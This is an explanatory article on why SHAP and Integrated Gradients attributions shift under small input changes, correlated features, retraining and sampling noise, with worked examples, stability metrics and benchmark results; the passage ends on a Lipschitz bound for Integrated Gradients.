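# Why SHAP and Integrated Gradients attributions change under small input perturbations and correlated features

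## What SHAP and Integrated Gradients compute

SHAP and Integrated Gradients (IG) are methods for explaining individual predictions of machine-learning models. Here, a model is a function $f$ that takes a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, called features, and returns one number. In a credit model, the features might be an applicant's income, debts and age, and the output might be a probability of default. In an image classifier, the features are pixel brightnesses and the output is the score of one label. Both methods give each feature an attribution, a number that represents its share in one prediction. The attribution is positive if the method treats the feature as raising the output relative to some reference level, and negative if it treats the feature as lowering it.

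*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper for financial regulators, cites a 2024 survey in which SHAP and feature importance were the explanation methods British financial firms used most. A lender can use SHAP to show how far income or credit history moved an underwriting decision. The paper also repeats a sample explanation from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, in which an insurer tells a customer that driving history had a 40% impact on the premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. It lists instability among the known limits of explanation methods, meaning that a small change to the input can lead to a drastically different explanation, though a customer could reasonably take a figure like that 40% as settled.

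Doctors and engineers also use attributions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) mentions clinical trials, intensive care alerts and cancer diagnosis. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced IG in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and used it to debug a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given protein. Several atoms in one molecule got identical attributions although they had different neighbours. This led the researchers to inspect the architecture, and they found that the network did not fully combine atom features with atom-pair features.

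*Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had worked with explanation methods. Of these, 70.6% reported using feature attribution, across 16 techniques. Most wanted to understand patterns in data (58.8%), build trust (58.8%) or debug a model (52.9%), and only 8.8% mentioned compliance with regulations. The sample is small, and people who like the tools may have been more likely to respond. Even so, 44.1% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

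### The Shapley value

The arithmetic of SHAP comes from cooperative game theory. Suppose that $d$ players can form any team $S$, and that a value function $v(S)$ gives the payoff each team would earn. In the early 1950s the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the payoff of the full team. Let the players join one at a time, credit each with the rise in payoff at the moment of joining, and average that credit over all $d!$ possible orders. The average is the player's Shapley value:

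$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all players and $|S|$ is the number of players in $S$. The term in square brackets is what player $i$ adds to team $S$. The fraction in front is the share of the $d!$ possible orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The members of $S$ can be ordered in $|S|!$ ways, and the players after $i$ in $(d-|S|-1)!$ ways.

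When this formula is applied to a model, the features are the players and the model's prediction is the payoff. Several researchers had applied it to predictions before Lundberg and Lee (2017) named the method SHAP, short for "SHapley Additive exPlanations", in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*.

### What the model predicts when a feature is missing

A credit model needs a value for every feature, so it cannot make a prediction with income simply left out. SHAP therefore requires a rule for $v(S)$, the prediction when only the features in $S$ are available. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) describes three common rules. Here, $x_S$ denotes the available values and $\bar S$ the set of missing features.

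- With a fixed baseline, the missing features take their values from one reference input $x'$, so that $v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$.
- With the marginal distribution, they take values from randomly drawn rows of the data, whatever $x_S$ happens to be, and the predictions are averaged: $v(S) = \mathbb{E}\,[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$. This gives marginal SHAP, which many papers call interventional.
- With the conditional distribution, the average runs only over cases that match the available values: $v(S) = \mathbb{E}\,[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$. This gives conditional SHAP.

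*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives a small dataset that shows the difference. Half of the rows are $(0,0)$ and half are $(1,1)$, the model is $f = x_1 x_2$, and the input to explain is $(1,1)$. When only $x_1 = 1$ is known, the prediction depends on how $x_2$ is filled in. With the baseline $(0,0)$, $x_2$ is 0 and the prediction is 0. With the marginal distribution, $x_2$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the average prediction is 1/2. With the conditional distribution, $x_2$ must be 1 because $x_1$ is 1, so the prediction is 1.

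The marginal average includes $f(1,0)$, the prediction for an input that never occurs. The conditional average uses only realistic inputs, but it requires a distribution that is typically unknown, as *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) points out, so users must approximate it.

If the features are independent, the available ones carry no information about the missing ones, and the marginal and conditional rules give the same result. Features in real data are seldom independent, and researchers disagree about which rule to use for dependent features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, describe the value function as often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley value attribution. Lundberg and Lee originally defined SHAP with the conditional distribution. To make it computable, they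 offered an approximation that assumes independent features, which amounts to the marginal rule, and "SHAP" has since referred to both quantities.

### Integrated Gradients

IG compares the input $x$ with a baseline $x'$ that represents the absence of signal, rather than removing features. It follows the straight line between them, so all features change together and in proportion. Sundararajan and colleagues used a black image as the baseline for images and all-zero word embeddings for text. Some users average the result over many baselines drawn from a distribution.

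At each point on the line, the partial derivative $\partial f / \partial x_i$ measures how steeply the output rises when feature $i$ alone rises. The list of all these derivatives is the gradient. IG adds up feature $i$'s derivative along the whole line and multiplies by the distance the feature has travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

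At $\alpha = 0$ the point in brackets is the baseline, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is the input.

The gradient at the input can miss a feature's contribution if the function is flat there. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a one-feature model, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, whose output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so using it alone would attribute nothing to the feature, even though the output has changed by 1 from its value at $x = 0$. IG instead averages the gradient along the path from 0 to 2 and multiplies by the change in input. The slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the attribution is $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$.

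In practice, software approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually came within 5% of the exact value, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Since IG needs gradients, it does not apply to models built from many decision trees, which are common in finance and medicine. SHAP can be used on these models because it needs only their outputs.

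### One example by both methods

For $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ with input $(2, 3)$ and baseline $(0, 0)$, the prediction is 6 and the baseline prediction is 0, so the attributions to $x_1$ and $x_2$ must sum to 6.

With this fixed baseline, SHAP averages each feature's contribution over two orders. If $x_1$ is added first, the output stays at $f(0,0) = f(2,0) = 0$, so $x_1$ gets 0. Adding $x_2$ then raises the output to $f(2,3) = 6$, so $x_2$ gets 6. In the opposite order, $x_2$ gets 0 and $x_1$ gets 6. Each feature's average is 3.

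For IG the path is $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, which equals $3\alpha$ on the path, and so

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = 2\int_0^1 3\alpha\,d\alpha = 3, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = 3\int_0^1 2\alpha\,d\alpha = 3.$$

Both methods give 3 and 3, which sum to 6, but this agreement depends on the function. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) derive the rule behind it in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. For a product of powers, measured from the baseline, the Shapley value splits the output equally among the product's features, while IG splits it in proportion to their exponents. The two splits match for $x_1 x_2$ because both exponents are 1, but they differ for $x_1^2 x_2$. The table adds two more cases, the minimum from Sundararajan and colleagues and the cube from Sundararajan and Najmi.

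| Model and input, with baseline (0, 0) | SHAP | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 x_2$ at (2, 3) | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
| $x_1^2 x_2$ at (2, 3) | 6 and 6 | 8 and 4 |
| $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3) | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 and 0 |
| $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at (5, 1) | 170 and 46 | 180 and 36 |

Neither column is clearly right. For the minimum, IG gives all the attribution to $x_1$ because $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the path and so the only one that limits the output. SHAP gives half to each feature because changing either one alone from its baseline leaves the output unchanged. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced IG, conceded that a preference between the two results seems "somewhat subjective".

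With two features, the baseline and the input are opposite corners of a rectangle. SHAP with a fixed baseline changes one feature at a time, moving along the edges, so it evaluates the model at the other two corners, $(2,0)$ and $(0,3)$. IG follows the diagonal. Sundararajan and Najmi connect the two methods by splitting each feature's change into many small steps and treating each step as a separate player. For a smooth function, the Shapley result approaches IG as the steps shrink. Either route can pass through inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as an image with half of its pixels blacked out on the edges, or a uniformly dimmed image on the diagonal.

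### The axioms, and what they leave open

There is no correct answer to test attributions against, so advocates of both methods argue from axioms, which are properties that any sensible attribution should have. Five axioms matter most here.

- Completeness: the attributions sum to the prediction minus the baseline prediction (or minus the average prediction, if the baseline is a distribution). Game theorists call this efficiency.
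- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions.
- The dummy axiom: a feature that the model does not use gets zero.
- Implementation invariance: two models that give the same output for every possible input get the same attributions, however differently their makers built them.

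IG satisfies all five, and so does SHAP with a fixed baseline. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) proves that, for games, the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies completeness, linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom. But the theorem is about the value function $v$, while users care about the model $f$. Each of the three ways to fill in missing features produces its own $v$, and hence its own "unique" attribution. Sundararajan and Najmi therefore consider the uniqueness result meaningless as a reason to trust any one of these attributions.

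The original uniqueness claim for IG had a different flaw. It relied on symmetry to single out the straight path, but symmetry only constrains cases in which two features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. Other researchers found paths that satisfy symmetry but bend in the remaining cases. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repaired the argument with additional axioms, including one that a change of units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, must not change the attributions.

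Completeness also makes attributions easy to misread. Take a model of one feature, $f(x) = x(4 - x)$, with baseline 0. At $x = 3$ the output is 3, so by completeness the attribution must also be 3. Yet the slope there is $-2$, so raising $x$ would lower the output. At $x = 4$ the attribution is 0, although the slope is $-4$. Bilodeau and colleagues prove much more general results of this kind. They quote a clinical-trial study in which Shapley values close to zero were taken as a sign that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival, an inference that is unsafe in general.

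All five axioms concern one input at a time. None limits how far the attributions may move when the input moves a little. The usual measure for that is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of change in a function's output to change in its input, or formally the smallest $L$ for which

$$|f(x) - f(y)| \le L\,\lVert x - y\rVert \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } y.$$

The Lipschitz constant $L$ of $f(x) = 3x$ is 3. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold has no finite $L$, and neither does a decision tree, because it jumps at every split. Lin and colleagues note that most neural networks have a finite constant because they are chains of layers that each have one. One can compute the constant for the model or for its attributions, which are also functions of $x$, and the two constants may differ widely.

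### Three things that people call instability

Complaints that attributions are unstable run together changes with quite different causes.

Input stability means that similar inputs to one fixed model get similar attributions. In the product example, raising $x_1$ from 2 to 2.1 raises the prediction from 6 to 6.3 and both attributions from 3 to 3.15, even though $x_2$ itself did not change. This is not a problem, because the attributions follow the prediction. Large changes in the attributions are worrying when the prediction barely changes.

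Retraining stability is the property that equally good models trained on the same task, with different random starts or fresh samples of data, give similar attributions for the same input. Implementation invariance does little to ensure this, since retraining almost never reproduces the same function everywhere. For example, if every row of a dataset is $(0,0)$ or $(1,1)$, the models $x_1 x_2$ and $x_1$ make identical predictions on every row. But at $(1,1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$, both SHAP and IG give attributions of 1/2 and 1/2 for $x_1 x_2$ and 1 and 0 for $x_1$. Lin and colleagues therefore separate weak implementation invariance, which requires equal attributions for models that agree on all conceivable inputs, from a strong version, which requires them for models that agree on the data manifold, the part of input space where realistic inputs lie. Conditional SHAP satisfies the strong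 version and gives 1/4 and 1/4 for both models.

Attributions can also differ between two runs of the same software on the same input and model. The exact Shapley formula for 30 features needs the value of over a billion teams, so most programs estimate the result. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) reviews the ways to do this. A program can draw random combinations of features or use Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method, which fits a weighted linear regression to the model's outputs for a sample of teams and uses the coefficients as attributions. The rows that fill in missing features are often a random sample as well. IG with one fixed baseline uses no random sampling, so its numerical error is the same on every run, but its attributions can vary between runs if the baselines are drawn at random. Taking more samples shrinks this kind of variation towards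 zero, but it does not reduce changes caused by moving the input or retraining the model.

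## How instability is measured, and how much of it is sampling noise

To test input stability, a researcher alters an input slightly, recomputes the attributions and measures how much they change. Which method looks stable can depend on the measure used. In the formulas below, $\phi(x)$ is the list of attributions for an input $x$, $x'$ is an altered copy of $x$, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the magnitude of a list of numbers, usually the square root of the sum of their squares.

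### Absolute, relative and rank measures

The local Lipschitz estimate, which David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola introduced in 2018, is the largest ratio of change in attributions to change in input among the copies tried:

$$\hat L(x) = \max_{x'\ \text{near}\ x} \frac{\lVert \phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert}{\lVert x-x'\rVert}$$

Yeh and colleagues proposed max sensitivity in 2019. It is the largest value of $\lVert \phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert$ for any $x'$ within a distance $r$ of $x$, without dividing by the distance between $x$ and $x'$. Sarpong and Commey point out that if the attributions have Lipschitz constant $L$, max sensitivity is at most $Lr$.

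Both measures depend on the units of the attributions, and different methods produce numbers on very different scales. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, therefore proposed relative input stability, which compares percentage changes:

$$\mathrm{RIS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\lVert \dfrac{\phi(x)-\phi(x')}{\phi(x)}\right\rVert}{\max\left(\left\lVert \dfrac{x-x'}{x}\right\rVert,\ \epsilon\right)}$$

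The inner divisions are feature by feature, and a small $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Despite the name, a higher value means less stability.

An invented example shows how far the measures can disagree. Two features both equal 1, and a test raises the first to 1.1. Method A's attributions change from (10, 5) to (10.5, 5), and method B's change from (0.2, 0.1) to (0.3, 0.1).

| Measure (lower is more stable) | Method A | Method B |
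|---|---|---|
| Largest absolute change | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Local Lipschitz ratio | 5 | 1 |
| Relative input stability | 0.5 | 5 |

B looks five times as stable on the absolute measures but only a tenth as stable on the relative one. The relative measure can also mislead, because it exaggerates small changes in attributions near zero. An attribution that goes from 0.001 to 0.011 has changed by 1,000%, but the difference wouldn't matter to anyone reading the explanation.

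Many users look only at the order of the features, so other measures compare rankings. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Top-$k$ overlap takes the $k$ highest-ranked features from each list and divides the number that appear in both sets by the number that appear in at least one (the Jaccard index). If attributions move from (0.31, 0.30, 0.02) to (0.30, 0.31, 0.02), the Euclidean distance between them is only 0.014, but the top-ranked feature changes.

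The first three measures report the worst case among the copies tried. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) instead averages the change over random noise and converts it to a score where 1 means no change. An average is less sensitive to one extreme copy, but it can hide a single direction in which the attributions are fragile.

None of these measures tests whether an attribution is correct. A method that gives every feature a score of 1, whatever the input, has a local Lipschitz estimate of 0 and a max sensitivity of 0, although it is uninformative. Requiring completeness does not help much, because a method could split the difference between the prediction and the baseline prediction equally among all features. That method would satisfy completeness and be very stable whenever the prediction is stable, but it would credit features the model never uses. Yeh and colleagues therefore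 paired max sensitivity with infidelity, the average squared error when attributions are used to predict how the output responds to a perturbation. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) also warns that stability alone does not guarantee faithfulness. It illustrates how much computation such tests take with an example of 100 images, 50 altered copies of each and 200 IG steps per copy, which requires a million evaluations.

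### Checking that the prediction has not changed

Suppose noise lowers an image classifier's output for "dog" from 0.9 to 0.2, and the baseline output is 0.1. By completeness, the attributions must then sum to 0.1 instead of 0.8, so they should change substantially. A test that counts this change as instability is measuring the model's sensitivity rather than a defect in the explanation.

Noise that looks harmless can often change a model's prediction. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) added random noise of at most 0.05 per pixel to copies of an image, and the model misclassified about half of them. When the limit was 0.06, it misclassified 85%. Agarwal and colleagues count only copies that keep the predicted class, as Ghorbani, Abid and Zou did in their 2019 attacks on attribution maps.

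Keeping the same predicted class is still a loose condition, since a probability can fall from 0.95 to 0.55 without changing the label. Kiourti and colleagues also limit how far the model's raw score for the class may move, but they set that limit high in their experiments, so it probably excluded little. Agarwal and colleagues instead change the denominator. Their relative output stability divides the percentage change in attributions by the change in the model's raw scores, and their relative representation stability divides it by the percentage change in the network's internal activations. The second measure is meant for cases where a model reaches the same label through different internal computations, so a good explanation should change.

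### The FASS benchmark

*Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (FASS; Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) is the largest of these tests to apply the same-class check. It used about 70,000 images from ImageNet, MS COCO and CIFAR-10, and four image classifiers: ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, ConvNeXt-Tiny and ViT-B/16. Each image went through five changes: a 15° rotation, a 20-pixel sideways shift, a 50% increase in brightness, random noise, and heavy JPEG compression.

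FASS compared four attribution methods: IG; GradientSHAP, which averages gradients at random points between baseline and input; Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heat map from a late layer of the network; and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the image. It used GradientSHAP with a single all-zero baseline, which makes the method close to a randomised version of IG, so the results provide little evidence about SHAP on tabular data.

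The same-class check removed most of the pairs. On average, the predicted class stayed the same in 34.5% of pairs for noise and 30.9% for rotation, but in only 1.0% for JPEG compression, 0.8% for brightness and 0.1% for the sideways shift. Without the check, up to 99% of the comparisons in some conditions would have been between explanations of different predictions.

That figure depends heavily on the set-up. The changes were not small, and the researchers did no extra training for CIFAR-10 or COCO. They enlarged CIFAR-10's 32-pixel images sevenfold and labelled them with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and for COCO they attached a new output layer. Predictions made this way are likely to be fragile. The published averages are also inconsistent. FASS reports that 63.3% of ImageNet pairs survive, but the highest survival rates it lists for the five changes average only 41%.

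For the remaining pairs, FASS scored the two attribution maps in three ways: structural similarity, which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast; rank correlation over all 150,528 pixel values; and overlap of the top 100 values. The composite score averages the three, with rank correlation rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The table gives the ImageNet results, with rank correlation converted back to its usual scale.

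| Method | Structural similarity | Rank correlation | Top-100 overlap | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.33 |

An overlap of 0.06 means only about 11 of IG's top 100 values stayed in the top 100. The correlation of 0.21 is weak, although Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar describe IG's importance ordering as preserved. The four methods ranked in the same order on all three datasets, and the gap between Grad-CAM and IG was about twice the largest difference between architectures for any one method. As the researchers explain, Grad-CAM leads because its map starts as a coarse 7 × 7 grid, which smooths over local changes.

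Attributions were less stable under geometric changes than under photometric ones, with average composite scores of 0.497 and 0.557 (JPEG compression scored 0.576). Because so few shifted or brightened images passed the check, this mainly compares rotation with noise. It is also biased against rotation. If a dog's ear turns by 15° and the attributions turn with it, the explanation is essentially the same, but a pixel-by-pixel comparison counts it as changed. Rotating the rotated image's map back before comparing would have been fairer.

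### Sampling error in SHAP

Estimated SHAP attributions vary from run to run even when the input stays the same. The simplest estimator draws $n$ random orders of the features, records how much adding a given feature changes the model's output in each order, and averages these changes. If the changes have standard deviation $\sigma$, their average has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. With $\sigma = 0.2$, 100 orders give a standard error of 0.02, and reducing it to 0.002 takes 10,000 orders.

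Two features whose attributions differ by less than this error cannot be ranked with any confidence. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, estimate how many samples per feature it takes to separate features $i$ and $j$:

$$n \approx \left(\frac{z}{\hat\phi_i-\hat\phi_j}\right)^2(\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2)$$

Here $\hat\phi_i$ and $\hat\phi_j$ are the estimated attributions, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 5% error rate. If both standard deviations are 0.2, a gap of 0.1 requires about 31 orders, a gap of 0.02 requires about 770, and a gap of 0.01 requires about 3,070.

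Goldwasser and Hooker then tested how much of a ranking they could verify, using neural networks trained on five datasets, with 30 inputs from each dataset and 50 runs per input. On German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, they could not confirm even the top-ranked feature for more than a quarter of the inputs at the 5% level. In those cases, the sample was too small to tell whether the top feature was correct.

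Kernel SHAP, the regression-based estimator, samples random subsets of features rather than random orderings. In *Shaping Up SHAP*, Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues (2024) ran it 20 times on one input, with 200 subsets per run, and recorded the four most important features each time. Of the features that appeared in any of the 20 lists, 74% appeared in all of them.

They removed this randomness by choosing teams systematically. With 15 features, 30 teams contain or lack exactly one feature, and another 210 contain or lack exactly two, so a budget of 30 or 240 teams gives the same answer every time. As with the constant explanation, however, a repeatable answer can be inaccurate. On a credit card dataset with a random forest model, attributions from the smallest such set explained on average only 2% of the variance in the exact Shapley values, although they matched closely for many other models.

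### The background sample

Marginal SHAP fills in missing features with values from a set of rows called the background sample. The SHAP documentation suggests 100 rows. Yuan, Liu and colleagues tested this suggestion on a neural network that predicts deaths in intensive care (*An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, 2022). They drew 100 background samples at each size from 100 to 1,000 and used each sample to explain the same 13,476 admissions.

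Increasing the background sample from 100 rows to 1,000 cut the variance of the attributions for age from 153 to 11. Sampling theory predicts a tenfold fall, and the variances for the variables in the study fell by factors of 5 to 23. The researchers also ranked the variables by total attribution over all admissions and split the ranking into quarters. The average overlap between matching quarters rose from 0.87 to 0.92 with the larger sample. The middle of the ranking was the least stable, with an overlap in the second quarter of 0.79 at 100 rows and 0.86 at 1,000. Adding up attributions over thousands of patients did not remove the noise, presumably because all the patients shared one background sample and its errors.

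Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, studied explanations of single predictions, where instability would affect a loan applicant. They used four tabular datasets and five types of model, from decision trees to the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data. For each test case, they kept the trained model fixed and computed SHAP values five times, each with a different background sample of 100 rows, which gives ten pairs of runs to compare. The results below are for Kernel SHAP on the FT-Transformer, with background rows drawn at random.

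| Dataset | Pairs of runs with a different top three | Pairs with a different leading feature | Cases where the five runs disagree on the leading feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 28% | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 30% | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 49% | 42.9% | 67.7% |

On the fourth dataset, ACS Income, 24% of pairs had a different top three. The study's opening example is a German Credit applicant whom the model rates a bad risk with probability 0.94. All ten pairs of runs disagreed about this applicant's top three features, and the size of the loan ranked anywhere from first to sixth. This case is extreme; for the median applicant, three features stayed in the top three in at least four of the five runs. High confidence did not guarantee a stable explanation, and on Give Me Some Credit, confident predictions sometimes had less stable explanations than uncertain ones.

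The share of pairs whose absolute distance exceeded the study's threshold rounded to 0%. Hwang and colleagues call this an illusion of stability because small changes in the numbers can reorder features with similar attributions. Their point about ranks holds, but the contrast between 0% and 49% also reflects where they set the thresholds. A pair exceeds the distance threshold only if its two runs are further apart than two randomly generated attribution lists typically are, but it exceeds the top-three threshold if a single feature is swapped.

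Larger background samples reduced the noise. On Give Me Some Credit, the share of pairs with a different top three fell from 49% with 100 background rows to 19% with 1,600. On Diabetes, it fell to roughly zero with all 313 training rows. On German Credit, it stayed at about 9–13% for the neural networks even with every training row, because the dataset's 16 features form 65,536 possible teams and Kernel SHAP evaluated at most 1,024 of them. The other three datasets have ten features or fewer, so the software could evaluate every team of features, and the background sample was the main remaining source of noise.

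Summarising the data by 100 cluster centres instead of drawing 100 rows made the runs agree much better with one another, but their explanations often differed from the one that used all the training data. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, 89% of the explanations from cluster centres had different top three features from that full-data explanation, compared with 6% for randomly drawn rows.

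In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) found less instability on two of their four datasets, one of them also a diabetes dataset, where SHAP gave almost identical attributions across 50 runs per input. They do not appear to have drawn a new background sample for each run, which probably explains much of the difference. Rerunning SHAP with the same sample cannot reveal the error that the sample introduces.

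### The number of steps in Integrated Gradients

IG's numerical error depends on $n$, the number of points in the sum that approximates the integral. For a smooth model and the simplest rule, which takes the gradient at the start of each step, a bound in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) implies that the error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. Halving the error therefore takes twice as many points, compared with four times as many orders for SHAP's sampling error. For $f = x_1x_2$ at $(2,3)$, where both exact attributions are 3, this rule gives $3 - 3/n$ for each feature, or 2.7 with ten steps and 2.97 with 100.

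Rerunning the software cannot reveal this error, so the usual check is completeness. In the example, ten steps give a total of 5.4 instead of 6. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that this gap equals the integral's numerical error summed over all features, so errors in individual features can cancel. For $f = x_1^2 - x_2^2$ at $(1,1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$, the exact attributions are 1 and −1. Ten steps give 0.9 and −0.9, which still sum to the correct total of 0.

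In real networks, too, the completeness gap can be small before the attributions have settled. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) applies a related integral to routes through an image network rather than to input features. The completeness gap was below 1% of the output change at the smallest step counts, but on most images the top-ranked routes needed 64 steps to overlap by more than 0.9 with those at 512 steps. Doubling the number of steps and checking whether the attributions change is safer than relying on the completeness gap.

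The number of integration steps needed depends on the model and the baseline. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) found 128 sufficient for AlexNet, an early image classifier. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) used 500 for three families of language models and 1,000 for a fourth, Qwen, which converged more slowly. *XU-RS* (2026) used 128 baselines for one language model, with 512 steps for 123 of them and 2,048 for the other five.

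### Separating noise from real change

Researchers can estimate how much of a change is noise by first rerunning the explanation on the unaltered input. If each estimate has a standard error of 0.02, two independent runs will typically differ by about $0.02\sqrt{2} \approx 0.028$. An attribution that moves by 0.03 after a small change to the input is therefore no evidence of input instability, but one that moves by 0.2 is.

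This step is especially important for ratio measures, because they divide by the size of the input change. If the true attributions stay the same but noise shifts the estimates by 0.028, an input change of 0.001 produces a local Lipschitz estimate of 28, and a smaller input change produces a larger one. Taking the maximum over many copies inflates the estimate further. High estimates for sampled methods such as Kernel SHAP and LIME, including the first published ones from 2018, may therefore be partly due to sampling noise.

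One way to reduce sampling noise is to use the same random subsets of features and the same background rows for the original input and the perturbed copy. Much of the sampling error is then the same in both attributions and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. With few features, researchers can avoid sampling error by evaluating every subset against the full background data.

Measuring how much each source contributes to instability requires varying one source at a time. Hwang and colleagues retrained the model with the explanation settings fixed, and separately changed the background sample with the model fixed. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on the two small datasets, and changing the background sample caused more on the two large ones. A source left uncontrolled can add to the measured instability. In one comparison of retrained models in *The Attribution Impossibility*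 (2026), 37% of feature pairs had an unstable order when each model also had its own test set, but only 23% did when all the models shared one.

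## Why small input changes move Integrated Gradients

Even for a function of two features, a small input change can greatly change IG attributions without changing the prediction. For $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0.99), $x_1$ is larger than $x_2$ along the straight line from baseline to input, so the output depends only on $x_1$ and IG gives (1, 0). If the input changes to (0.99, 1), $x_2$ is larger along the line and IG gives (0, 1). Each feature has changed by only 0.01, and the prediction is still 1.

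SHAP values computed with the same fixed baseline hardly change. At (1, 0.99), if $x_1$ is added first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and $x_2$ adds nothing. If $x_2$ is added first, it raises the output to 0.99 and $x_1$ adds the last 0.01. Averaging over the two orders gives 0.505 for $x_1$ and 0.495 for $x_2$. At (0.99, 1), the values are 0.495 and 0.505.

The local Lipschitz ratio, the change in attributions divided by the change in input, is 100 for IG here. It rises to 1,000 for the inputs (1, 0.999) and (0.999, 1), and it grows without limit as the two inputs get closer. For SHAP, the ratio is 1 however close the inputs are.

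With a fixed baseline, a Shapley value averages differences between predictions, so it changes slowly if the prediction does. The maximum meets this condition because its Lipschitz constant is 1. IG adds up gradients, which can jump even where the output does not. For the maximum, the gradient switches between (1, 0) and (0, 1) across the line $x_1 = x_2$. For IG attributions to change slowly, the gradient must therefore change slowly too.

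### A bound for smooth models

For models whose gradient does change slowly, a short calculation limits how far IG can move. Let $x'$ be the baseline, $x$ the input and $\tilde x = x + \eta$ a slightly altered input, where $\eta$ has magnitude $e$. Let $\bar g(x)$ be the average gradient on the line from the baseline to $x$, so that $\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\,\bar g_i(x)$. The change in feature $i$'s attribution then has two parts:

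$$\mathrm{IG}_i(\tilde x) - \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = \eta_i\,\bar g_i(\tilde x) + (x_i - x'_i)\,\bigl[\bar g_i(\tilde x) - \bar g_i(x)\bigr]$$

The first part arises because the perturbation slightly changes the feature's distance from its baseline. If the model has Lipschitz constant $L_f$, the magnitude of its gradient is at most $L_f$, so this part is at most $L_f e$ over all features.

The second part arises because the line itself has moved. Its baseline end stays fixed and its input end moves by $e$, so a point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along moves by $\alpha e$. If the gradient has Lipschitz constant $L_g$, it changes there by at most $L_g \alpha e$. The average of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is one half, so the average gradient changes by at most $L_g e/2$. No feature travels further than $D$, the distance between baseline and input, so this part is at most $L_g D e/2$. Together:

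$$\lVert \mathrm{IG}(\tilde x) - \mathrm{IG}(x)\rVert \le \left(L_f + \tfrac{1}{2} L_g D\right) e$$

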